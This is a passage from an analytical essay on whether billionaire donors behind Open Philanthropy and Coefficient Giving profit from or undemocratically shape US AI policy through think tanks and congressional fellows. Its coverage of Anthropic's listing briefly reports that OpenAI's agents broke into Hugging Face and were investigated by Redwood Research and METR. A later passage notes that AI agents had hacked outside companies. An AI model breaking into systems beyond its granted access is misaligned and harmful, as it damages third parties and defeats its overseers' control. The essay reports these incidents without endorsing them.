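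Some Democrats dislike the movement too. One Democratic donor, who had invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". On the left, Gyauch-Lewis argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (The New Republic, 2026) that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. This criticism targets the donors' wealth, whereas the White House memo attacked their warnings about AI.

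## Do the funders stand to profit from the policies?

Tim Stretton's complaint about conflicts of interest and Ted Cruz's letters both assume that the people who pay for AI policy staff have money riding on the outcome. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they were meant to restrain. The argument has four steps:

1. Moskovitz and Tuna own part of an AI company.
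2. The people they pay for in Washington favour certain rules on AI.
3. Those rules would make the company more valuable.
4. The couple therefore pays for the staff, at least in part, to protect their investment.

The couple owned part of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, until early 2025, and several researchers at think tanks they funded promoted licensing. It is much less clear that licensing would have helped Anthropic, and no one has produced evidence that the couple paid for staff in order to make money.

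### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy's relationship with OpenAI began with a donation of $30 million in general support, which the foundation recommended in March 2017 at $10 million a year (Open Philanthropy, 2017). As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work with one other director. The foundation expected this partnership to matter more than the money because it offered a say in how OpenAI handled safety. The foundation received no shares, so it did not profit from OpenAI's later rise in value.

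The funders also had business and personal ties to people at OpenAI. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016, and that Asana and OpenAI shared a board member. The investment gave Altman a reason to want Asana to succeed but gave Moskovitz no share of OpenAI. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

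The Amodeis and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz invested in its first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Anthropic named Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Moskovitz also attended Anthropic's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026).

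Three people at Open Philanthropy or its grantees had closer ties to Anthropic than a passive investor would. One was Luke Muehlhauser, the foundation's senior programme officer for AI governance and policy, who sat on Anthropic's four-member board in October 2023 and left it in May 2024. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. But directors have legal duties to their company whether or not they own shares, so Muehlhauser had duties to an AI developer while he was helping to run the foundation's grants on AI policy.

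Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. His term ended on 31 December, according to VentureBeat. The trust can choose some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. RAND said it had reviewed the position for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, confirms that the trust's special shares carry no economic rights. Matheny could not profit from the role, but he held it around the time he was recommending licensing to Congress.

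Karnofsky's tie is the most valuable financially, because his household had a very large stake in Anthropic's success. He was still Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy in October 2023, when his wife, Daniela Amodei, was Anthropic's president. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Anthropic had hired him as well. Anthropic's seven founders, including Amodei, have promised to give away 80% of their shares, and the Associated Press valued that promise at $112 billion when the company listed. This implies an average holding of about $20 billion per founder, of which each would keep about $4 billion.

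### What the 2025 transfer changed

In October 2023 Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from Anthropic would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". This promise was not legally binding. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the whole stake into a nonprofit. Levine told The New York Times that they did this so they would not personally profit from a sale of the shares.

The stake was then worth roughly $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Politico put Moskovitz's fortune at nearly $19 billion in 2023, so the stake was probably only a few per cent of it. By the listing in November 2026, the stake was worth billions.

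The transfer removed the couple's private gain from a higher share price, but not every reason to want one. The nonprofit that holds the shares has more to give away when they rise. If it supports the same causes as Coefficient Giving, a rule that helped Anthropic could lead to more funding for AI policy staff, which would increase the couple's influence, though not their wealth. Levine would not name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell who votes the shares, whether the nonprofit has sold any, or which groups will receive the proceeds.

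The transfer also came after Horizon's first fellows, the RAND licensing proposal and most of the Biden administration's work on AI. While the couple still owned the stake themselves, the only safeguard was Moskovitz's promise to give the returns away. He appears to have kept it, which is decent evidence about his motives in 2023, but officials and fellows at the time had to trust that he would.

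Moskovitz's recent statements seem to go against his financial interest as an Anthropic investor. On the day Anthropic listed, The New York Times published his view that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." He said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". Such statements are weak evidence of motive, but an owner who wanted the highest price for the shares would have had good reason to stay quiet that day.

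### Does licensing favour the leading companies?

Licensing became the test case for capture because Matheny, Jeff Alstott and Paul Scharre of CNAS had argued for it, and all three worked at think tanks the foundation supported. The evidence about congressional fellows is much weaker, since no one has shown that a Horizon fellow pushed for licensing.

Deborah Raji expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the few companies able to comply with licensing rules. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," she told Politico. Suresh Venkatasubramanian agreed that limits on who may work on risky AI would put today's leaders in "the pole position". Much of the cost of getting a licence is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, security staff and safety tests however many customers it has. A large company can spread that cost over a lot of revenue, while a new one may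 have to pay it before it has earned anything.

Levine thought the rules would burden the largest companies most, and argued that start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because they build less dangerous systems and would not need a licence. Politico reported that many AI experts doubted that the largest companies would be hit hardest.

Much of the disagreement depends on where the law sets its threshold and which competitors one has in mind. Levine is right about start-ups that build applications or small models, since a high threshold would spare them the cost of licensing. But a company trying to catch up with OpenAI must eventually cross the threshold, probably with less money than OpenAI has when it does, and Raji is right about companies in that position. Licensing could therefore burden the leaders and still protect them from their most serious future rivals.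 A lot would also depend on the licensing agency's speed and discretion, since a slow or friendly agency would favour companies that already held licences.

Leaders of the AI companies disagreed about licensing. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to require licences for advanced AI, which critics saw as a way to protect OpenAI from competitors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on Twitter in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic, while the foundation's link to OpenAI was a grant that could not pay a return. Clark's opposition therefore weakens the claim that the grantees promoted licensing for Anthropic's benefit. It doesn't disprove the claim, because a company can benefit from a rule that one of its founders dislikes, and Anthropic declined to discuss its policy goals with Politico on the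 record.

### The Washington Examiner's case about chip exports

The Washington Examiner made a more detailed version of the charge in April 2026, using documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny served in Biden's White House from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he brought in Benjamin Buchanan, a CSET colleague, on an Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment to help write AI policy. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration asking it to keep such export controls. Because Open Philanthropy had provided nearly all of CSET's money and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, the newspaper presented the case as a possible conflict of interest.

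Export controls probably do help Anthropic. They make it harder for Chinese companies to train competing models, and the cost falls mostly on chipmakers such as Nvidia. Export controls therefore support the third step of the capture argument better than licensing does.

The rest of the case is weaker. Georgetown kept Buchanan on its payroll, but the documents show that the federal government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for his White House work. The timing also weakens the case, since Anthropic was a new company in 2021 and the letter the Washington Examiner cites came four years after Buchanan arrived. OpenAI and Google also gain when Chinese rivals lack chips, and officials had an obvious military reason to restrict the chips.

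Buchanan told the newspaper that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken orders only from Biden and his senior aides. The newspaper conceded that his and Matheny's ties to CSET did not mean its donors had dictated their opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them. That explanation is more plausible, but it raises a different complaint, about how donors' preferences reach government, which would matter even if Moskovitz had never bought a share.

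### How the companies acted on bills

OpenAI mostly did not welcome safety rules once legislators wrote them into bills, which is evidence against the claim that such rules serve the leading AI companies. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and would have allowed the state to sue over catastrophic harm. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that Congress should set such rules instead.

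Anthropic's position was more mixed. It first asked legislators to remove a provision from the bill that would let the state act before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies meet the state's requirements through federal or European safety commitments. The two companies also disagreed over whether the federal government should block state rules. That spring OpenAI had asked the White House to shield AI companies from them. When Republicans in Congress then proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, Amodei argued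 against it in The New York Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed ban.

OpenAI's record is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety rules benefit the biggest companies. Altman supported licensing in general terms in 2023, but OpenAI fought or tried to soften stricter state rules when they became likely. Anthropic's record fits the capture argument better. By 2025 it was supporting rules that groups funded by Open Philanthropy also wanted, and in 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

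Anthropic's behaviour has at least two possible explanations. It may expect to gain from rules it can meet more easily than its competitors, particularly since it sells itself as the safest laboratory. Or its leaders, many of whom come from the same circles as Open Philanthropy's staff, may believe that the risks are serious. Either could lead it to support a law like SB 53, so we can't infer from that support which is right. The negotiations over SB 1047 are a little more informative. Anthropic tried to weaken the enforcement powers that would have constrained it most, as one would expect of a company that saw regulation as a burden, and then gave the amended bill only lukewarm support.

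### Anthropic's listing and its employees' money

Until 2026, the question of whether funders stood to profit was mainly about one couple's investment. It grew much larger on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading and its founders and employees became a potential source of charitable money far bigger than Moskovitz's fortune. The figures below come from Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

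| Source | Estimated value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion, at $95 a share | mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts of shares | $53 billion, at $95 a share | follows the employees' gifts |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns | $74 billion, at $87.64 a share | no timetable announced |
| The founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion, at $83 a share | founders' shares locked for up to a year |

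About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company gives three shares for every one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every one that newer staff pledge. The founders' pledge is the least certain part of the total, since the company describes it in its own filing as a "voluntary, revocable" expression of intent. Most of the total will probably go to causes other than AI policy. But Coefficient Giving is on course to give away about $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, so even a small fraction of the Anthropic money could change who pays for AI policy work.

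Coefficient Giving is well placed to direct some of the new wealth. Transformer reported in March 2026, in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that the grantmaker was inviting donors of more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, one of which covers AI safety. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, called Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and wrote that people expected it to be one of the two main channels for the new wealth, along with the OpenAI Foundation.

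Some of the money could also reach Horizon without passing through Coefficient Giving. Horizon refuses corporate donations, but a gift from an Anthropic employee is not obviously corporate, even if the company matched it. Employees can also give through donor-advised funds, which are the source of more than half of Horizon's recorded grants. A fellow in a congressional office could then be paid partly from Anthropic shares, and neither the office nor the public would necessarily know.

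Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, rejected the suggestion that it was becoming an arm of Anthropic. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith, adding that Coefficient Giving had no personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He said he had "basically no idea" how much money would come, because Anthropic's donors were a collection of individuals. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Berger said Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, but that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

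Berger also defended private funding for the oversight of AI. Governments move slowly, he said, and "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves". His example was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems. Coefficient Giving gave it about $36 million in November 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI called in Redwood and the evaluation group METR to investigate.

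This defence works best when the money doesn't come from the companies being examined. Moskovitz's fortune came mainly from Facebook. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argued that the defence is weaker for money from Anthropic shares. If the price of AI shares falls, the budget for checking AI companies falls too, perhaps just when problems at those companies have caused the fall. Researchers and policy staff whose income depends on Anthropic's share price would also have a reason to avoid damaging it, even if they own no shares themselves.

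Karnofsky has acknowledged part of the problem. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, quoted him as writing that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company. Anthropic's safety policy, which Karnofsky helped rewrite, requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and has turned down other gifts to protect its reputation for impartiality. According to Transformer, the Center for AI Safety and several similar groups had published no policy on donations from employees of the leading laboratories.

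Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal alone is poor evidence for this, since grantmakers turn down most applicants and may doubt that a protest group is effective. The evidence would be stronger if Coefficient Giving funded critics of every laboratory except Anthropic, but no one has shown that it does.

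From the other political side, Crozier (2026) argued in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that the company's allies back organisations that publicise the dangers of AI. The word "allies" covers both people who own part of Anthropic and people who merely share its founders' worries, but only the owners gain when its shares rise.

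It is also becoming less accurate as a description of the safety movement. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that prominent figures in AI safety broke with the company before it listed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, protested outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI, which would directly hurt Anthropic's business. It is unclear how long critics like these can find funding once Anthropic's employees are among the field's largest donors, and it will stay unclear at least until the staff can give away most of their shares in 2027.

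## Is the influence undemocratic even if nobody profits?

Many critics would object to Moskovitz and Tuna paying for AI policy staff even if the two had never owned shares in Anthropic. Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist at Ohio State University, argued in *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018) that the influence of the rich can be undemocratic even when they mean to serve the public. She developed the argument in her book *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022).

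Complaints about Open Philanthropy tend to mix three objections that apply even if nobody has a corrupt motive: wealth gives donors a say that other citizens lack, lawmakers and voters don't know who is paying, and nobody can vote the donors out. These objections should be considered separately because a good answer to one may not answer the others. For example, publishing every donor's name would end the secrecy but leave the donors just as powerful.

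### Unequal power

The objection from unequal power can be set out like this:

1. Citizens of a democracy should have an equal opportunity to influence the laws that bind them.
2. People who pay for policy staff and research gain influence over those laws.
3. Only the very rich can pay for staff and research on this scale.
4. These payments therefore give the very rich more influence than a democracy should allow.

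Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, has defended the principle of equal opportunity. In *Just Giving* (2018), he wrote that big philanthropy is often "the conversion of private assets into public influence". In *Rob Reich Responds* (2018), an answer to reviewers of the book, he explained that the principle covers informal public debate as well as voting. He also thinks the tax deduction for charitable gifts further amplifies the voices of the wealthy. A donor who supports Horizon through a donor-advised fund can take that deduction, so other taxpayers in effect share the cost of the donor's choice.

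Saunders-Hastings puts more weight on who controls matters that citizens should decide together. In *Philanthropy and Democracy* (2022), a Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast interview, she gives the example of the Gates Foundation, which offered money to states applying for federal education grants if their plans matched its reform priorities. A rich donor's preferences helped to decide public policy, even though perhaps nobody involved had a selfish motive and the officials presumably wanted more money for schools.

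The principle of equal opportunity is too broad as it stands. Newspaper editors, union leaders and famous scientists also have more influence than most people, and few would call them a threat to democracy, so the objection needs a reason to treat money differently. In *Reconsidering ‘Patriotic Philanthropy’ in the Second Trump Administration*, the law professors Lemos and Charles (2026) offer one for private gifts to government. They argue that lobbying and campaign spending have only a limited influence on officials, and that this inefficiency protects self-government because a person who wants a policy must persuade many others. A donor can avoid that work by giving money only if the government adopts the policy. They call this the "benevolent dictator" objection, and it applies even when the policy is good.

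A senator who takes a Horizon fellow promises nothing in return, so the fellow is not a gift of that kind. Lemos and Charles also describe a weaker effect that fits this case better, in which available money draws officials into projects they would not otherwise pursue. A Senate office with a free AI specialist will probably do more work on AI, whereas it might have done more on housing if the specialist had worked on that.

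The inequality is greater for think tank grants, at least in money, since hardly anyone else could have given CSET $97 million. But any reader can try to rebut a think tank's published research, whereas rivals may never hear the advice a fellow gives an office in private. How serious either inequality is depends on how much staff and research change policy.

Saunders-Hastings also worries about paternalism. In *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, she and Reich define it as an attempt to influence people that expresses the judgement that they can't choose or act well for themselves. It need not involve force or leave anyone worse off. In their example, wealthy parents set up a trust that pays their adult children in stages and with conditions. The children can refuse the money, and they gain if they accept it, but the terms still insult them.

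This worry applies better to the public than to the host offices, since a senator who accepts help with an unfamiliar subject has no reason to feel insulted. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Smith that philanthropy suits causes that are "sort of non-majoritarian", where the ethical argument is strong but a majority may not vote for it. That is easy to defend when donors spend their own money on health care abroad, one of his examples, but harder when they want a law, because the law will also bind the people who would have voted against it. Berger was not talking specifically about legislation, and elected members would still have to pass any such law.

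Saunders-Hastings and Reich recommend unconditional gifts, which leave recipients in control. Open Philanthropy's grants do fairly well by this standard, since Horizon received general support and the grants to RAND left the spending largely to Jason Matheny. But donors who choose recipients who share their priorities have little need for conditions.

### Concealment

The complaint about secrecy has a simpler structure:

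1. Lawmakers and voters need to know who pays for advice in order to judge how far to trust it.
2. These arrangements hide the people who ultimately pay.
3. Lawmakers and voters therefore can't judge the advice properly.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress would adopt policies without knowing about the conflicts of interest behind them. "It's all kind of hidden," he said in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

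Disclosure matters more when Congress depends more on outside expertise. Congressional offices often take fellows because they lack the knowledge to check arguments themselves, so they have to rely on trust, and the source of the money is one of the few clues they have. A defender might answer that an argument is just as good whoever paid for it, but that is true only for people who can check it.

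The arrangements only partly hide the donors. Open Philanthropy and Horizon both described the fellowship publicly, so any office that wanted to know about the connection could have found out. But the public still can't see whose money comes through the donor-advised funds that supply more than half of Horizon's recorded grants. Reich ends *Just Giving* by noting the growth of such funds and of philanthropic companies that disclose even less.

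This objection applies more strongly to fellows than to think tanks. Readers of a senator's bill can't tell whether a fellow drafted part of it, let alone who paid the fellow, whereas a CSET report has CSET's name on it and a private foundation's grants can be looked up in its tax returns. Jeff Alstott's licensing proposal is an intermediate case, since the congressional staff who received it presumably knew where it came from but the public did not.

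### Missing accountability

The objection about accountability concerns the donor's position rather than the donor's wealth:

1. People who have power over public decisions should answer to the public.
2. Donors who pay for policy staff and research have some of that power.
3. Voters can't remove a donor, and no customer or competitor can force a foundation to change course.
4. These donors therefore have power for which they don't answer.

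Larry Kramer, who had recently become president of the Hewlett Foundation, thought this view of accountability was too formal. In Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, he compared foundations to federal judges, who are not elected but still respond to public opinion. Reich agreed that concern for its reputation can constrain a foundation, but he saw this as a drawback because it leads foundations to avoid risky projects, which he considered the best reason to have them.

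Fellows are more accountable to voters than think tank researchers are, because a fellow works for an elected official whom voters can remove. A researcher at RAND or CSET answers to no elected official, but also has no power to make law. In both cases, voters have no control over the donor's decision to pay for specialists in AI rather than in something else.

Reich's "discovery" defence of foundations treats their lack of accountability as an advantage. Companies want returns and elected governments are open to political pressure, so both find it hard to pay for experiments that may take decades or fail. He gives the example of the Senate, which had voted to end nearly all National Science Foundation funding for political science. Foundations can fund long or risky experiments, and a democracy can then adopt what works. In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, he applied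 the defence to policy advocacy, which he accepts if the resulting ideas "come to win the approval of citizens and public officials".

Early funding for AI safety fits this defence well. Berger said his colleagues took up the subject about ten years ago, when it seemed weird, because they saw a small chance of an enormous outcome. Events since then have made their interest seem much less eccentric.

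The defence fits research grants better than fellowships. Reich wants foundations to try out ideas, and the public and its officials to decide which ones to adopt. A think tank helps develop the ideas, but a fellow works inside an office that is supposed to judge them. If the same donor pays for an idea and for the specialist who explains it to a senator, the senator's approval is weaker evidence of independent judgment. This matters less if Horizon is right that its fellows disagree about the dangers of AI.

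Saunders-Hastings agrees that democracies need experiments but asks why the rich should choose them. In Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, she suggested taxing philanthropists and letting anyone propose a use for the money, with a jury or a lottery to pick the winners. Reich replied that this seemed no different from what the National Science Foundation already does, and that foundations are better protected from politicians. He also admitted he did not know whether foundations produce enough discoveries to justify their tax advantages. His theory therefore gives a standard for judging Open Philanthropy but does not settle whether it meets that standard.

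### What the consent of elected officials settles

The most direct reply to all three objections is that elected members choose their fellows, supervise them and decide the policy, as Senator Heinrich's office stressed. On this view, the donor only offers help that an elected official accepts.

Saunders-Hastings and Reich take the consent of elected officials seriously. Their example is an AIDS programme that the Gates Foundation launched in Botswana in 2000, on terms that elected officials there accepted. By 2005, deaths from AIDS had fallen significantly, but child and maternal deaths had risen. Critics suspected that the programme's higher salaries had drawn doctors away from primary care. Saunders-Hastings and Reich still think it would have been outrageous for the United States to block the programme, because Botswana's officials had judged it their best option. They add that people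 can freely choose the best option from an unfair set, and that others should then try to improve the bargaining position of the people choosing.

Congress has much less excuse than Botswana for having poor options, because its members control their own budgets and staff limits and chose to stop funding the Office of Technology Assessment. The argument from consent is therefore stronger for Congress as a whole, but weaker for a single member, who can't raise the staff limit alone and gains nothing by turning away a free specialist. Lemos and Charles warn that officials "may be all too eager" to accept gifts, since refusing one can look rude or politically unwise.

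In their earlier work, Lemos and Charles considered gifts that officials request less troubling because the official sets the priorities. They now find such gifts worrying too, especially when the executive uses them to get around Congress's control of spending. In Horizon's fellowships, officials set only some of the priorities. The office decides whom to hire and what work to assign, but Horizon and its donors decided in advance that the candidates would be specialists in AI and related technologies.

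Consent is a weaker defence in federal agencies. Lemos and Charles point out that federal law generally stops agencies from accepting voluntary services or spending more than Congress has appropriated. Congress can therefore restrain the executive by refusing to fund its plans, and privately paid staff partly escape that restraint. Congress did authorise outside staffing in the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but a general permission from 1970 is weak evidence that members today would approve of a particular donor's AI specialists.

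Consent may also hide long-term harm. Lemos and Charles argue that private money can make a government look more capable than its own budget allows and weaken public support for funding it through taxes. Berger is more hopeful, and told Smith that people who gain expertise with philanthropic money could later work for regulators. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow, which supports him, but one hire doesn't show whether free fellows make Congress less willing to pay for specialists itself.

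The reply that lawmakers consent to taking fellows answers much of the objection about accountability, since voters can punish a lawmaker who takes bad advice. It only partly answers the objection about concealment, because a senator may know who pays the fellow while the voters do not. It does little to answer the objection about unequal power, because a senator who agrees to take one donor's specialist does not give other citizens the same chance to supply one.

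### Other defences of private funding

Think tanks point out that they all need money from someone. The Center for a New American Security told Politico that it accepts funds from "a broad range of sources" if the purposes fit its mission, and that it takes no institutional positions on policy. This is a good answer to anyone who finds Open Philanthropy uniquely sinister, but not to Reich or Saunders-Hastings, who would ask the same questions about other rich funders. A think tank with many funders can risk offending one, which CSET could hardly do when nearly all its money came from Open Philanthropy. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin raised a similar concern about the independence of foundations' grantees, and Reich agreed.

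A stronger defence is that expertise helps lawmakers resist lobbyists. Remco Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices need in-house specialists partly so that corporate lobbying does not overpower them. If companies already supply most of the technical advice that Congress hears, removing the specialists whom donors fund would give the companies even more influence, rather than make citizens more equal. Donations could then bring the system closer to equality, even though few people are rich enough to make them.

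Saunders-Hastings gives this defence some support. In her review of Theodore Lechterman's book *The Tyranny of Generosity*, she observed that powerful economic interests often capture the institutions of existing democracies. Arguments for keeping philanthropy out of public decisions assume that public institutions respond to citizens better than donors do, and she thinks this may not always be true. Reich also said that foundations are small beside governments and companies. He called the Gates Foundation's $3 billion a year "puny" next to the more than $600 billion the United States then spent each year on schools. The comparison is less reassuring in a narrow field, where a few million dollars can pay for a good share of the specialists.

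The defence also applies only where the donors and the companies want different things. In 2023, Sam Altman and several researchers at think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded supported licensing, and Senator Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Specialists from this network did not obviously counter OpenAI's influence on that issue, although they could have done so on others.

Finally, donors may check one another. Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy's Mike Levine noted that other groups, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund congressional technology fellows. In Boston Review's *Policy Advocates*, the legal scholar Paul Brest treated advocacy for policy change as part of the pluralism that foundations support. Rival donors make it harder for one billionaire's view to go unchallenged, but only where they disagree, and they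 do nothing for a cause with no rich backer. Boston Review's *Co-opting Nonprofits* adds that the people behind foundations are often close to, or the same as, the people who fund political campaigns. Saunders-Hastings doubts that what government most needs is to hear more of the views of the rich.

### Changing the funder

A good way to test these arguments is to keep the arrangement the same and change who pays, as David Skaggs did with his comparison to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC). Reich used a similar test on Diane Ravitch, who had criticised several foundations for promoting controversial school reforms. He wondered whether she would have celebrated them if they had promoted reforms she liked. If so, he thought, she objected to the policy rather than to the foundations' power.

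If a bank paid for the fellows through a nonprofit like Horizon, and they worked for the committees that write banking law, most people would object, even if the senators chose and supervised every fellow. Tim Stretton would too, given his rule about funders' policy interests. But a bank has money at stake, so someone could object to the bank's conflict of interest and still accept a donor who had nothing to gain.

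AIPAC is a better test because its aims are political. Anyone who accepts Horizon's fellows but would reject AIPAC's needs to name a relevant difference. One possible difference is that AIPAC lobbies Congress, while the law largely forbids foundations to lobby, as Brest notes. That difference is real but limited, since Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm lobbies. The range of opinion among the fellows may be a better one. If Horizon's fellows disagree about AI risk, and an AIPAC programme would accept only people who shared its position, the AIPAC programme would be worse. Evidence about how Horizon selects fellows therefore matters more than its statements of neutrality.

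The critics have to pass the same test. Critics who don't object to fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science can say that its programme covers science in general, so it does less to push one subject up the agenda. Ted Cruz does less well on this test, because he objected to Eric Schmidt's associates partly for their work on algorithmic discrimination, which is a complaint about their policies.

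If 100,000 people each gave Horizon $30 a year, enough to cover its spending in its first independent year, the objection about unequal power would lose most of its force, but voters still could not remove the donors. Saunders-Hastings notes that a large group of small donors can also exercise control at the expense of the people affected. Almost every private group that tries to influence policy, including popular ones, therefore lacks accountability. That lack is a poor reason to single out a billionaire unless the billionaire also has far more power than other citizens.

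### Does it matter that the public agrees?

A Politico poll in September 2026 found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The poll drew wide coverage, including Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

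These results help donors answer the charge that they are forcing a fringe belief on the country. Reich accepts foundations' policy ideas if citizens and officials come to approve of them, and a large majority of the country now shares the worry about catastrophic AI risk behind these grants. Berger's remark about non-majoritarian causes no longer describes that worry.

But the agreement came late. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. A substantial minority, but probably not a majority, already shared the donors' worry when the first Horizon fellows were at work. Public agreement in 2026 can't authorise choices that donors made in 2019 or 2022.

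The polls also don't show what changed people's minds. Donors' money may have helped spread the concern, and if so, citing public agreement in the donors' defence would be partly circular. Other causes are also plausible. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) noted that the Politico poll followed warnings from industry figures, and AI agents had recently hacked outside companies. YouGov's figures also show a rise among liberals but not conservatives, which suggests party politics played some part.

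More basically, a person can believe in a risk without wanting Congress to deal with it first. Pollsters can find majorities worried about many things, but a senator's office has time for only a few. Quinnipiac's analyst said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. That concern partly overlaps with the donors' interests, since a terrorist could use AI to make a biological weapon, but it also covers fraud and other ordinary crimes that Open Philanthropy's critics wanted Congress to address. A senator also can't infer from the Politico result which policy to choose, because someone who fears catastrophe might favour licensing, export controls or a ban.

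Whether the donors set the agenda depends on what Senate offices would have done if public opinion had been the same but the donors had cared about something else. If Moskovitz and Tuna had worried most about facial recognition, Horizon might have trained specialists in that, and most Americans might well have agreed that it was a problem too. If the same Senate offices would then have spent 2023 on facial recognition, the donors set the agenda, regardless of how many people agreed with them. If the offices would have worked on catastrophic risk anyway, the donors mainly helped with a priority that elected officials had already chosen.

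## Does paying for staff and research usually change policy?

A donor can change what a Senate office works on without changing the senator's mind. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) sets out a theory of how this happens. The theory is about lobbyists, but it also fits specialists whom the office doesn't have to pay. The evidence for such effects is limited. Studies of congressional staff find small effects and studies of corporate charity find somewhat clearer ones, but none of these studies covered privately paid AI fellows.

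### Influence without persuasion

Hall and Deardorff pointed out that lobbyists spend most of their time with politicians who already agree with them. This doesn't fit either of the common assumptions about lobbyists, that they buy votes with campaign contributions or that they persuade undecided politicians. Vote buying would also imply implausibly low prices. By one estimate Hall and Deardorff cite, farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180.

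In their alternative, a legislator cares about many subjects but lacks the staff time to make much progress on most of them. A lobbyist who specialises in one subject offers a legislative subsidy, meaning free labour, information or drafting for lawmakers who already share the lobbyist's aims. This lets the lawmakers do more about one of their goals without changing what those goals are.

Suppose a senator has five policy aides who each work 40 hours a week, or 200 hours in total. They spend 20 hours on AI and 180 on everything else. The office then gains a free AI specialist for another 40 hours. Here are three things that could happen:

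| What the office does | Hours on AI | Hours on other issues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the specialist arrives | 20 | 180 |
| Uses the specialist as general help and keeps its old priorities | 24 | 216 |
| Gives the specialist all the AI work and moves its aides to other issues | 40 | 200 |
| Has the specialist work on AI and adds 20 hours of its aides' time to help | 80 | 160 |

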